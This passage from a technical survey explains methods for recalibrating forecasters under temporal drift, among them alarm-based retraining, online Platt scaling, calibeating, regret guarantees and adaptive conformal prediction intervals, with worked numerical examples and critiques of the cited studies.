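Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, argue that a model's reliability should be stable as well as good on average. They trained a loan-default model on loans issued before 2010 and tested four policies on the loans issued in each year from 2010 to 2018. The full data set has 1.35 million loans, about 20% of which defaulted. They define volatility as the sum of the average absolute yearly changes in the c-statistic and in the expected calibration error. They assign a cost of 5 units to each retraining and 1 unit to each recalibration.

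| Policy | c-statistic | Calibration error | Brier score | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on three years of data | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Act only on an alarm | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

The alarm policy compares the distribution of the loan applications with that of recent years. It does nothing if the two are similar, recalibrates after a moderate change if the calibration error is high, and retrains after a large change. Over nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice. These updates cost 7 units at the stated prices, so the total of 12 presumably includes the initial training.

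Yearly recalibration improved calibration but raised volatility. Rahman and Tabassum attribute the volatility to isotonic regression fitting noise in small samples. That may explain the early years, but an average year has over 100,000 loans, so lag is a more likely cause in later years. Each year's map came from the previous year's loans, so its error changed whenever the default rate moved.

The case for the alarm policy is weak. Rahman and Tabassum took the candidate thresholds from the drift values of the test years and chose among 23 distinct policies by their results on the same nine years. The confidence intervals for volatility overlap widely. They are also hard to interpret, because the interval for the static model, 0.033 to 0.078, does not contain the model's estimate of 0.032. Resampling the years changes their order, which creates jumps that never happened.

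Low volatility is also a questionable goal, since it penalises improvements as much as deteriorations. A version of the alarm policy with one fewer recalibration had a calibration error of 0.026, but Rahman and Tabassum preferred the version in the table, with an error of 0.032, because its volatility was lower. In addition, an alarm based on the inputs would miss a change like the one that affected EuroSCORE if better care reduced deaths while the mix of patients stayed the same.

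### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

Whether an alarm beats continuous updating depends on how often and how suddenly the calibration changes. The table gives rough typical errors, in percentage points, for a forecaster who says 70%. The calculation assumes an ideal alarm. It bets on the right alternative with its full stake when the change begins, and after a jump it estimates the new correction from all outcomes since the jump.

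| Change | Running average with the best weight | Ideal alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 10 points every 1,000 outcomes | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Jump of 10 points every 10,000 outcomes | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Steady drift of 10 points per 1,000 outcomes | 3.0 | 4.2 until the first alarm |

An alarm is the better choice for rare jumps because it adds no noise during quiet periods. Under steady drift it reacts too late, because the evidence builds up so slowly that the alarm comes after about 720 outcomes, when the forecaster is already 7 points off. Several memories weighted by their errors should come close to the middle column even if the best weight is unknown, although with yes-or-no outcomes the weights may take thousands of outcomes to settle. A forgetting factor that varies with a well-chosen error signal lies between the two approaches. It adds little noise in quiet periods but needs time to detect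 a change before shortening the memory.

Recurring drift is difficult for all of them. If calibration differs between winter and summer, an updater that has forgotten last winter must learn the correction again, and an alarm must detect the same change every year. Keeping the raw forecast in the pool helps if the base forecaster was well calibrated in one of the seasons. An updater can also save the map that worked last winter and add its output to the pool as another forecast. Wang and colleagues' bound on the overhead rises by only 2% when the pool grows from 23 to 24 forecasts.

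If the cause of a change can be measured, a forecast can take it into account. Wang and colleagues used TabICL, a pretrained model for tables of data, to make a forecast whose inputs included an index of how strict the government's pandemic measures were. On its own, this forecast had an error of 723 MW. Adding it to MELO's pool lowered MELO's error from 656 to 621 MW, and also using it in the memories' corrections lowered the error to 602 MW. The gain was largest during the lockdown, when the error fell from 1,086 to 896 MW.

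## Guarantees that assume nothing about the drift

Choosing a memory length, a prior or an alarm threshold involves guessing how the forecaster's calibration will change. Some theorems hold without such a guess, for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent picks to make the forecasts look bad. They include regret bounds, which limit an updater's extra loss compared with a reference, and calibration guarantees, which limit the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

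A regret bound does not imply calibration, because the reference may itself be miscalibrated. For the overconfident forecaster who said 10%, 50% and 90%, the best logistic map turned the 50% forecasts into 46%, although half of those events happened. An updater with no regret against that map could stay 4 percentage points off on those forecasts forever.

Calibration does not imply a low loss either. Someone who had said 39% for all of that forecaster's events would have been perfectly calibrated but would have had a worse Brier score.

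### Online Platt scaling

Gupta and Ramdas call their updater online Platt scaling, or OPS. It adjusts the intercept and slope with the online Newton step, a second-order update that keeps a 2 × 2 matrix A, which starts with 100 in both diagonal cells and zero elsewhere. With g for the gradient of the log loss on the newest outcome, the updates are

A ← A + gg′

(intercept, slope) ← (intercept, slope) − 10 × A⁻¹g

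If the first forecast is 70% and the event does not happen, the intercept moves from 0 to −0.069 and the slope from 1 to 0.941. The next raw forecast of 70% then becomes 67.4%.

The multiplier of 10 makes the updater forget old outcomes even though the matrix has no forgetting factor. Suppose the forecasts are calibrated, half at 30% and half at 70%. After t outcomes the intercept cell of A is about 100 + 0.21t, so each new outcome removes a fraction 2.1/(100 + 0.21t) of any error in the intercept. The updater's memory is therefore about 48 + t/10 outcomes, which is 148 after 1,000 outcomes and about 1,050 after 10,000. It always relies mainly on the latest tenth or so of the stream.

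The theorem for OPS compares its total log loss with that of the best fixed intercept and slope, chosen after all the outcomes are known. It requires raw forecasts between 1% and 99% and a reference map with intercept² + slope² of at most B², where B is at least 1. For any sequence of T outcomes, the regret is then at most

2(e^B + 10B) × log T + 1

B = 1 is just large enough to include the map that leaves forecasts unchanged. The limit is then 118 after 100 outcomes, 177 after 1,000 and 235 after 10,000. Per forecast, it falls from 1.18 to 0.02, so in the long run OPS does as well as the best fixed map.

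The theorem's limit on extra log loss is much larger than the likely amount. By the formula for noise error, the growing memory of OPS would add about 15 to the total log loss over 10,000 forecasts if nothing drifted. The best map lowers the overconfident forecaster's log loss by about 5 per 100 forecasts, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only after about 4,200 outcomes. The theorem also assumes settings matched to B, so it doesn't strictly cover the fixed settings that Gupta and Ramdas used in their experiments.

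With plain gradient steps, regret grows with √T instead of log T. The older aggregating algorithm has a smaller regret bound than the Newton step, but its running time grows with the 24th power of T. Refitting the map to all past outcomes after each new one leads to regret that grows in proportion to T in the worst case.

### When no fixed map fits

Suppose a forecaster always says 70%, and the events happen 80% of the time for the first 5,000 forecasts and 60% of the time for the next 5,000. The best fixed map leaves the forecast at 70%, so an updater that never changed the forecast would have zero regret. But it would be 10 points off throughout, and its total log loss would be about 240 higher than that of an updater that knew both frequencies. Zhang, Bombara and Yang (2024) explain in *Discounted Adaptive Online Learning* that low regret ensures good performance only if some fixed reference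 performs well.

The path-length bounds used for MELO deal with this by comparing the updater with a moving reference. Discounted regret keeps a fixed reference but gives recent losses more weight. After T outcomes it is

the sum over t of λ^(T − t) × (updater's loss at t − reference's loss at t)

The reference that minimises these weighted losses can change as T grows, so it follows the drift. Setting λ to 0 at one step and 1 at all others restarts the sum from that step, as an updater does when it discards its record after an alarm.

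Zhang and colleagues show that gradient steps of a constant size have the smallest worst-case discounted regret, up to a constant factor, when the losses have limited slope and the parameters have a limited range. This gives some theoretical support to the constant-step updater, but the step size that achieves the guarantee is a poor choice for recalibration. If the updater corrects only the intercept and keeps it between −1 and 1, the formula with λ = 0.98 gives a step of 0.4, eight times the 0.05 in the earlier example. For forecasts of 70%, this implies a memory of only 12 outcomes and a typical noise error of almost 10 percentage points. The step is so large because the theorem has to cover linear losses, while the log loss curves upward around its minimum, so smaller steps are safe.

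The bound for a variant that sets its step size from recent gradients has an explicit constant. In the same example, the variant's weighted average log loss exceeds that of the best fixed intercept by at most 0.14 per forecast. A memory of 50 outcomes actually adds about 0.005 to the log loss for one parameter. Zhang and colleagues also treat λ as given, so their theorem doesn't help with choosing the memory.

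Their preferred algorithm improves on gradient steps by keeping its starting point as a permanent prior while it gradually forgets old data. Feeding the prior back at every step in the second-order update has the same purpose.

### An opponent who sees the forecast

No updater that computes its forecast by a fixed rule can be calibrated on every sequence. An opponent who knows each forecast can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is 50% or lower. If the updater forecasts 70%, the event doesn't happen. If it then lowers its forecasts, the event still doesn't happen until a forecast reaches 50%. The forecasts therefore differ from the observed frequencies by at least 50 percentage points on average.

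In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can escape by choosing its forecast at random. The opponent may know the probabilities with which the forecaster picks each number, but not the number itself. Gupta and Ramdas describe a simple version that Foster published a year later. The forecaster uses only the values 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and records how often events happened after each. It then follows two rules:

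1. If the record for some value lies within 5 points of that value, it forecasts that value.
2. Otherwise there are two neighbouring values of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks one of them at random, and favours the one whose record is less wrong.

Suppose events happened 53% of the time after forecasts of 45%, and 44% of the time after forecasts of 55%. The first rate is 3 points above 50%, the boundary between the two forecasts, and the second is 6 points below it. The forecaster says 45% with probability 6/9 and 55% with probability 3/9. If the event happens, a forecast of 45% makes its record worse and a forecast of 55% makes its record better. If the event does not happen, the effects are reversed. With these probabilities the expected harm and help cancel, so the opponent gains nothing from either outcome.

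A drawback of randomising is that two identical patients could receive different forecasts on the same day. A softer definition of calibration makes it unnecessary. The opponent's trick depends on a sharp boundary, where the event never happens after a forecast of 50.1% and always happens after one of 49.9%. If both forecasts count mostly toward the same group, half of the events in that group happen and the forecasts look calibrated. Marx and Kuleshov (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, prove that with smoothed groups a forecaster can stay calibrated on any sequence without randomising, even if the opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Mannor, Shamma and Arslan (2007), in *Online Calibrated Forecasts*, show that a forecast which tracks past outcomes and emphasises recent ones is "weakly calibrated" for any sequence of yes-or-no outcomes.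 The running average therefore also has a worst-case guarantee, although not a strict one.

### Calibeating

A forecaster that looks only at past outcomes can be calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. When Gupta and Ramdas ran Foster's randomised method on hourly rain records from Pittsburgh, it forecast 35% every time after about 2,000 forecasts, close to the overall frequency of 37%. Kuleshov and Ermon (2017), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, address this problem by starting from an existing forecaster. They sort its forecasts into bins and run a separate randomised calibrator in each bin, which keeps most of the forecaster's ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

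Online recalibration turns existing forecasts into new ones that must be calibrated and score almost as well as the originals. This is possible only for proper scores, and absolute error is not one. On the repeating sequence of two non-events and one event, a calibrated forecaster has to predict 1/3, with an average absolute error of 0.44, while a miscalibrated forecaster who always predicts 0 has an average absolute error of 0.33.

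Foster and Hart use the name calibeating for a more ambitious goal, which is to lower the original forecaster's Brier score by its entire calibration error, leaving only the refinement term. The simplest method, tracking, replaces a 75% forecast with the frequency of events after earlier forecasts between 70% and 80%. If events followed 85% of those forecasts, the new forecast is 85%. This is histogram binning with a running average in each bin, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes.

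Tracking can score worse than no correction at first, because the group frequencies are still noisy. Suppose it handles the overconfident forecaster's 100 forecasts in random order, starting each of the three groups from the raw forecast. Its average Brier score would be 0.229, compared with 0.210 for the uncorrected forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts in the same proportions, it would score 0.202, close to the refinement term of 0.197.

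Gupta and Ramdas combine calibeating with online Platt scaling (OPS) in two ways. TOPS corrects the forecast with OPS, then applies tracking in ten bins of the corrected forecast. HOPS replaces tracking with Foster's randomised method inside each bin. Only HOPS has a calibration guarantee, since the opponent can defeat any deterministic method, including TOPS.

### The guarantee in numbers

For HOPS with bins of width ε, the expected calibration error after T outcomes is at most

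ε/2 + 2/(ε√T)

Calibration error here is the average distance between the stated probability and the observed frequency, weighted by how often the forecaster used each probability. Narrower bins reduce the first term of the guarantee but increase the second, so the guarantee is tightest at a bin width of 2/T^(1/4), where it also equals 2/T^(1/4).

The table compares this with Marx and Kuleshov's smoothed guarantee, converted to the same average distance for ten groups, and with the calibration error a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show by chance.

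| Outcomes | HOPS, ten bins | HOPS, best bin width | Smoothed, ten groups | Calibrated forecaster, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no limit | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The overconfident forecaster has a calibration error of 0.09 without correction. The HOPS guarantee falls below 0.09 only after about 244,000 outcomes, while the smoothed guarantee does so after about 1,200. However, the smoothed guarantee covers only calibration, so a forecaster who always states the overall frequency could satisfy it. Marx and Kuleshov extend the smoothed guarantee to preserve the accuracy of an existing forecaster.

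These guarantees also cover only the stream as a whole. A forecaster who always says 70% is perfectly calibrated over the whole stream if events happen 80% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second half. A method can even lower its cumulative error by being wrong today in the opposite direction from yesterday. Someone who acts on today's forecast cares about today's error, so calibration error over recent outcomes is a better measure of an updater under drift.

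### The experiments of 2023

Gupta and Ramdas tested the methods on four public data sets: responses to bank marketing, credit defaults, customer churn and fetal health. On the first three, they trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on 1,000 cases and used the next 1,000 to fit a fixed Platt map. The fetal health data set was smaller, with 626 cases for training and 300 for the fixed map.

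To create drift, they sorted the cases by one characteristic. The bank's customers, for example, arrived roughly in order of age. They also compared OPS with what they call windowed Platt scaling, which, despite its name, refits the map to all past outcomes every 500 cases, or every 100 for fetal health. They repeated each test 100 times.

With drift, TOPS had the lowest calibration error on all four data sets. OPS was the best method without calibeating, ahead of the refitted map, the fixed map and the uncorrected forest. HOPS, which has a calibration guarantee, usually improved on OPS, but less than TOPS, which is the same method without that guarantee. On shuffled data without drift, TOPS was still the best, and the gaps between the other methods were smaller. The loss of sharpness (how far the groups' frequencies differ) was about 0.005 or less in nearly every test. The theorem for TOPS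 allows a loss of 0.12 after 5,000 outcomes with ten bins.

Windowed refitting came close to OPS on all the real data sets but did much worse in two simulations with stronger drift. In one, the share of events rose from 50% to 90%. In the other, the direction in which the inputs varied most turned by 180 degrees. The growing memory of OPS probably explains much of the difference. OPS relies on roughly the latest tenth of past outcomes, while refitting to all of them gives the first outcome as much weight as the latest.

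The evidence for real drift is limited, because sorting customers by age changes only the mix of cases, without any calendar time passing. The comparison did not include an updater with an ordinary forgetting factor. An online version of the beta map did better than OPS in most tests, but adding tracking brought their results close together. Doubling or halving the width of the bins hardly changed the results.

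### The best possible rate

*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) shows how many outcomes it takes to recalibrate a forecaster to an expected calibration error of at most ε while worsening its Brier score by at most ε². The method of Kuleshov and Ermon needs a number proportional to 1/ε⁸, which *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun, 2023) reduced to 1/ε⁴. Hu and colleagues reduce it further to 1/ε³ and prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

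The algorithm keeps the calibration error small while preventing the Brier score from rising above that of the original forecasts. At each step it gives more weight to whichever goal it is meeting less well, then randomises between two neighbouring forecasts so that neither outcome can worsen the weighted total by more than a small amount. It improves on earlier work by treating the goals unequally, because the limit on the Brier score is much tighter than the limit on calibration error.

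The proof that 1/ε³ is necessary uses a base forecaster whose events happen with exactly the probabilities it states. Its forecasts cycle through evenly spaced values between 25% and 75%. With ε = 0.05 there are 11 such values. The observed frequency for each value still differs from that value by chance, and reducing the typical difference to about ε takes on the order of 1/ε² outcomes per value. The number of values is on the order of 1/ε, so the total is on the order of 1/ε³.

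A method could reach calibration sooner by forecasting 50% every time, since all the outcomes would then inform a single frequency. But this would raise the Brier score by 0.025, ten times the 0.0025 the definition allows. The limit therefore comes from chance in the outcomes and applies even when the forecasts need no correction.

Ignoring constant factors, ε = 0.1 requires 1,000 outcomes and ε = 0.05 requires 8,000. Working through the constants in the proof of Hu and colleagues gives about 230,000 outcomes for ε = 0.1. HOPS needs only 160,000 for the same calibration error, although its guarantee on the Brier score is much weaker. For smaller errors, the new proof's better rate outweighs its larger constant. At ε = 0.01, it requires about 220 million outcomes, compared with 1.6 billion for HOPS.

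The same method can be applied after calibeating. If the base forecaster uses no more than about 1/ε different values, the combination achieves a calibration error of ε and a Brier score within ε² of the refinement term, again after about 1/ε³ outcomes, times a logarithmic factor. It can also start from several base forecasters and compete with the best of them, with an added penalty that grows only with the logarithm of their number.

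Hu and colleagues tested the methods on a neural network that classified images as cats or dogs. They replayed 2,000 test images 100 times in random order, for 200,000 forecasts, and flipped each label with a probability of 20% from forecast 100,001 onward. In a second test, without drift, a network sorted images into 100 classes, and the methods corrected the probability of its top class over a million forecasts.

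| Method | Calibration error, cats and dogs | Calibration error, 100 classes | Accuracy, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw forecasts | 0.154 | 0.233 | 65.5% |
| Calibeating | 0.058 | 0.085 | 62.1% |
| Recalibration | 0.012 | 0.031 | 64.4% |
| Calibeating, then recalibration | 0.013 | 0.066 | 63.5% |

The actual errors are far below the theoretical guarantees. Calibeating probably did worse on the cats and dogs because its running averages never discount old outcomes. In the second half of the stream, outcomes from before the labels changed still carried a mean of 69% of the weight in each average. Recalibration steers the cumulative error toward zero, so it could offset old errors with new ones. Its low error therefore doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were at any one time.

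The test stream drifted in a single jump and repeated the same images, which makes it easier than most real streams. The comparison also left out OPS and the exponentially weighted updates, so it does not show whether the new algorithm beats a simple updater with a suitable memory.

### Guarantees that improve when little changes

Methods built for an opponent are wasteful when the world is quiet. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, give an algorithm whose guarantee tightens by itself. They measure change in two ways. C is the total distance between the true probabilities and their median, added up over all the outcomes. W is the number of stretches during which the true probability stays constant. The average calibration error is then at most about the smaller of

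(√T + (TC)^(1/3))/T and √(W/T)

The user does not need to know C or W. The algorithm starts with a guess about C and doubles it when the calibration error grows too large, and it adapts to W by testing for change.

The table gives the result for 10,000 outcomes, without the constant and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the guarantee grows with the amount of change but not how large the error would be.

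| What happens to the true probability | C | W | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.010 |
| One jump of 10 points, halfway | 500 | 2 | 0.014 |
| Steady drift of 10 points in total | 250 | 10,000 | 0.024 |
| Ten jumps of 10 points, up and down | 455 | 11 | 0.027 |
| An opponent who makes half of the events certain and the rest impossible | 5,000 | up to 10,000 | 0.047 |

A few clean jumps barely weaken the guarantee. Under steady drift, W is useless because the probability never stays constant, but C remains small.

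For calibration measured by squared errors, Liu and colleagues had to change the set of values that the forecaster may use, because an evenly spaced grid has needlessly many values far from the truth. Their algorithm works in periods, each twice as long as the one before. In each period it places a fine grid around the average outcome of the previous period and uses coarser steps farther away. When conditions are stable, the total squared error grows only with the logarithm of T, and against an opponent it grows with the cube root of T, the best rate known.

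The theory assumes a forecaster who sees only past outcomes, which limits its use for recalibration. Suppose the chance of rain is 10% on half of the days and 60% on the other half. C then grows by 0.25 a day, although nothing drifts and a good base forecaster would be perfectly calibrated. One remedy is to run a copy of the algorithm in each bin of the base forecaster's predictions, as HOPS does with Foster's method. C would then mostly measure drift within the bin, but each copy would receive only a fraction of the outcomes.

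Liu and colleagues report that another team, led by Huang (not the Huang behind the OMPB correction head), independently reached a guarantee based on W. Their work covers only the average distance, not squared errors, but it extends to forecasters that use information about each case and must be calibrated within many groups at once.

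## Updating prediction intervals and whole distributions

Many forecasts of a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, come with an interval instead of a probability. A forecaster's 90% intervals are calibrated when they contain 90% of outcomes. Each outcome is either a hit (inside the interval) or a miss (outside it), so an updater can correct intervals with much the same tools it uses for event probabilities.

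### Widen after a miss, narrow after a hit

Conformal prediction methods build intervals from a base forecaster's past errors. For a 90% interval, the simplest version finds the error size that 90% of past errors stayed below and extends the interval that far above and below the new forecast. This works if the order of the outcomes carries no information. Under drift, old errors may be a poor guide to new ones.

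Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep this method and update a single number, the working level. It is the share of past errors that the interval is wide enough to contain, and it starts at 90%. The updates are

after a miss: working level ← working level + step × 0.9

after a hit: working level ← working level − step × 0.1

With a step of 0.05, a miss raises the level by 4.5 percentage points and a hit lowers it by 0.5, so the changes cancel out when one outcome in ten is a miss. The table shows ten outcomes for a demand forecast whose past errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts (MW).

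| Outcome | Working level | Interval, forecast plus or minus (MW) | Size of error (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 16.4 | 6 | hit |
| 2 | 89.5% | 16.2 | 3 | hit |
| 3 | 89.0% | 16.0 | 12 | hit |
| 4 | 88.5% | 15.8 | 19 | miss |
| 5 | 93.0% | 18.1 | 8 | hit |
| 6 | 92.5% | 17.8 | 14 | hit |
| 7 | 92.0% | 17.5 | 2 | hit |
| 8 | 91.5% | 17.2 | 24 | miss |
| 9 | 96.0% | 20.5 | 18 | hit |
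| 10 | 95.5% | 20.0 | 5 | hit |

The level ends at 95.0%. The ninth error would have fallen outside the original interval, so the widening prevented a miss. But the evidence for widening was weak, because intervals with exactly 90% coverage have two or more misses in ten about 26% of the time.

### Why the miss rate must approach 10%

The updates amount to subtracting 0.1 steps after every outcome and adding a whole step after every miss. After T outcomes, therefore,

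misses − T/10 = (current level − starting level) / step

In the table the level rose by 0.05, which is one step, and there was one miss more than expected.

The level never goes more than one step outside the range from 0 to 100%. Above 100%, the rule issues an unlimited interval, which always contains the outcome, so the next update lowers the level. Below 0%, it issues an empty interval, which always misses, so the next update raises the level. The right-hand side of the equation therefore stays bounded, and dividing by T shows that the miss rate approaches 10%.

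With a step of 0.05 and a start at 90%, the number of misses can never be more than 3 above target or 19 below it. Over 1,000 outcomes, the miss rate must therefore lie between 8.1% and 10.3%. These limits require no assumptions about the data, so they hold even if an opponent picks the outcomes. With a step of 0.005, they widen to 21 above and 181 below.

### The step as an update weight

If new errors are distributed like past ones, an interval at working level L misses with probability 1 − L. The average update then lowers the level by step × (L − 0.9), so each outcome closes, on average, a fraction of the gap to 0.9 equal to the step. The step is therefore the update weight w. The memory length is 20 outcomes for a step of 0.05 and 200 for a step of 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used.

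The noise error follows the formula for a running average, with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 as the variance of one outcome. Even if nothing changes, the working level typically differs from 90% by 4.8 points with a step of 0.05 and by 1.5 points with a step of 0.005.

Gibbs and Candès also bound the combined error for conditions that change at random but have stable long-run behaviour. If the right level moves by an average distance D per outcome and the step is w, the mean squared gap between the actual miss rate and 10% is at most about D/w + w/2. This bound is lowest at w = √(2D), so the step that minimises it doubles when drift quadruples. If the right level moves by 0.01 percentage points per outcome, that step is 0.014. The cube-root formula for steady drift gives about half that, so the bound is a better guide to how the step should grow with drift than to its size.

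They tested the rule on daily volatility forecasts for twelve stocks and measured coverage over two-year stretches. They highlight four stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, for which intervals at a fixed 90% level clearly failed. With the updates, coverage on all twelve stayed close to 90%. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, with about 3,000 counties reporting in order of time zone. Coverage at a fixed level dropped sharply when the time zone changed, but with the updates it stayed near 90%.

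Gibbs and Candès divided each volatility error by the forecast, which kept the typical error fairly stable over time. When they didn't divide, coverage varied much more around 90%.

### Right only on average

Long-run coverage is easy to achieve with useless intervals. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a baseline called the trivial predictor, which cycles through unlimited and empty intervals. For a 90% target, nine intervals in ten are unlimited and one is empty, so the predictor misses exactly one outcome in ten on any data.

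The rule of Gibbs and Candès can do something similar on a smaller scale. If the ninth error in the table had been 21 MW instead of 18, the working level would have risen to 100.5%, and the tenth interval would have been infinitely wide.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, study a variant that adjusts the width of the interval directly. With a step of 2 MW, for example, a miss adds 1.8 MW on each side and a hit removes 0.2 MW. They prove that with a fixed step, the variant keeps returning to intervals that contain nothing and intervals that contain everything, even if every outcome comes from the same distribution.

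Checking coverage over shorter periods doesn't expose the problem. Over 1,000 outcomes, the number of misses from perfect 90% intervals typically differs from 100 by 9 or 10. By the equation above, the rule with a step of 0.05 is typically within one or two of 100, because its level can't move far. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that, for electricity demand in New South Wales, coverage over rolling windows of 1,000 outcomes was steadier with a fixed step than with a shrinking one, although the fixed step's actual coverage at any moment swung much more. After a run of misses, the fixed step compensates with intervals that are too wide. A miss count that stays closer to the target than chance would explain is therefore a warning sign.

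*The Benefit of Being Bayesian in Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Lu and Yang, 2024) notes that the coverage guarantee keeps improving as the step size grows without limit, so an updater tuned only for long-run coverage would end up close to the trivial predictor.

### Shrinking the steps

Angelopoulos and colleagues shrink the step as outcomes accumulate, using 1/t^0.6 at outcome t in their tests. If the distribution is stable, the width then converges to the right value, and coverage approaches 90% at every moment, not just on average. The long-run guarantee still holds but is weaker. For errors between 0 and 1, the miss rate after 10,000 outcomes is guaranteed to be within 5 percentage points of 10%, compared with 0.2 points for a fixed step of 0.05.

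The drawback is that the intervals depend on an ever longer history. The step has fallen to 0.004 by outcome 10,000, so the intervals respond slowly to a change. The guarantee still holds if the user raises the step again after a shift, but it weakens with each reset.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how tight a long-run guarantee can be before it harms the intervals. Over 10,000 outcomes, perfect 90% intervals typically miss 1,000 times, give or take about 30. If the margin allowed for the miss rate over T outcomes shrinks no faster than 1/√T, the guarantee leaves room for this chance variation, and enforcing it does not change how fast the errors accumulate. Meeting a tighter guarantee requires deliberately issuing wrong intervals.

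If the margin shrinks as 1/T^β, with β above 1/2, the number of outcomes on which the updater's hits and misses differ from those of perfect intervals must grow as T^β. The fixed-step rule has β = 1, so it differs on a constant share of outcomes, however long it runs.

Gui and colleagues reach the best possible rate with a simple method. It uses the ordinary interval from all past errors unless the next outcome could push the miss count outside the permitted range. In that case it gives an unlimited interval if there have been too many misses and an empty one if there have been too few. With β = 1/2, this method differs from perfect intervals on about √T outcomes, compared with about T^0.75 for shrinking steps with the same guarantee. At 10,000 outcomes that is a tenfold gap, ignoring constants. However, the comparison assumes no drift, and the method weights all past errors equally. Gui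 and colleagues leave open how to combine such a guarantee with good coverage under drift.

### Discounting the errors themselves

An updater can also set the interval's width from the sizes of past errors, discounted by age, instead of from its own hits and misses. Yesterday's width then has no effect on today's, so no correction is needed after a wide interval. The paper on discounted regret by Zhang and colleagues takes a step in this direction. It applies its method to the problem of Gibbs and Candès and obtains guarantees that depend on the observed data.

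Zhang, Lu and Yang use a Bayesian version, which mixes a discounted record of past errors with a fixed prior distribution. The prior keeps the same share of the mixture forever:

share of the prior = √(1 − λ) / (λ + √(1 − λ))

For a forgetting factor λ of 0.98, the prior's share of the mixture is 12.6%, so the prior carries about as much weight as seven outcomes. To get a 90% interval, the updater uses the error size that 90% of the mixture lies below.

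Mixing in a prior protects against sequences on which the record of past errors alone fails. In one test, the errors alternated between 0 and 1, so the median of the record kept jumping between the two. The extra loss from using the median grew in proportion to the number of outcomes. With a prior in the mixture, the extra loss grew much more slowly.

The recommended default prior is uniform over all possible errors, which can make the intervals much too wide. Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 MW but could reach 100 MW. If the prior's share is 12.6%, the 90% interval extends 26.4 MW each way instead of 16.4 and contains about 99% of outcomes. If the largest possible error is 30 MW, it extends 18.8 MW and contains 94%. A prior concentrated where errors usually fall would widen the intervals less, and the theory allows one as long as it gives some weight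 to every possible error.

On forecasts of AMD share volatility, the Bayesian intervals contained 89.9% of outcomes, compared with 90.1% for the rule of Gibbs and Candès, and the two methods had almost the same total quantile loss. For a 90% limit, this loss is 0.9 per unit when an error exceeds the limit and 0.1 per unit when it falls short, so it penalises both misses and intervals that are too wide. This test gives little reason to prefer either method on accuracy.

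### Measuring the gap at every step

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) replaces long-run coverage with a stricter measure. Regret is the sum, over all intervals, of the absolute gap between 90% and the probability that the interval contains the next outcome, given the past data used to build it. An unlimited interval has a gap of 10 points and an empty one a gap of 90, so the trivial predictor has an average gap of 18 points and its regret grows in proportion to T.

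They assume that outcomes are independent but that their distribution can change. For N abrupt changes in T outcomes, their method has a regret of about

√((N + 1)T)

For gradual drift, it is about

√T + K^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

K is the total distance the distribution of errors moves. The distance at each step is the largest change in the probability that an error is below any given size. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors. Liang and colleagues prove that, apart from those factors, no method that sets its widths from past errors can do better in the worst case.

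Dividing by T gives the average gap. With N abrupt changes, this is √((N + 1)/T). A stable stretch lasts T/(N + 1) outcomes on average, and an estimate from that many outcomes has a chance error of the same size. If the number of changes stays the same, four times as many outcomes halve the gap.

For gradual drift, the main term in the gap is the cube root of K/T, the drift per outcome. An updater with a memory of h outcomes has a noise error of about 1/√h and a lag error of about h × K/T. The two are equal when h is (T/K)^(2/3), which makes both (K/T)^(1/3). Halving the gap requires drift that is eight times slower. More data at the same rate of drift don't help, because the updater has to discard the old outcomes.

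| Change in the distribution of errors | Average gap, 10,000 outcomes | Average gap, 80,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| One jump | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Nine jumps | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| Gradual drift, 0.1 in total | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Gradual drift, 0.1 per 10,000 outcomes | 0.032 | 0.025 |

The algorithm doesn't require N or K as inputs. It works in rounds that triple in length, starting at 3 outcomes. It keeps the interval width fixed within each round and sets it from the errors in the previous round. During a round, it compares the number of misses since every possible starting point with the number expected. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, it returns to short rounds.

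The alarm threshold in the theorem is far too high for practical use. In the round that starts at about outcome 1,100 and lasts 2,187 outcomes, the alarm would go off only after roughly 6,000 misses in a row. A working version needs a much lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms. The independence assumption also excludes many real series, in which one large error tends to follow another.

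### Recalibrating a whole distribution

Some forecasters issue a full probability distribution for a quantity, which gives the probability that it will be at or below any threshold. If a forecast gives a 30% chance that demand will be at most 950 MW, but outcomes have fallen below the forecaster's 30th percentile 40% of the time, the corrected probability is 40%.

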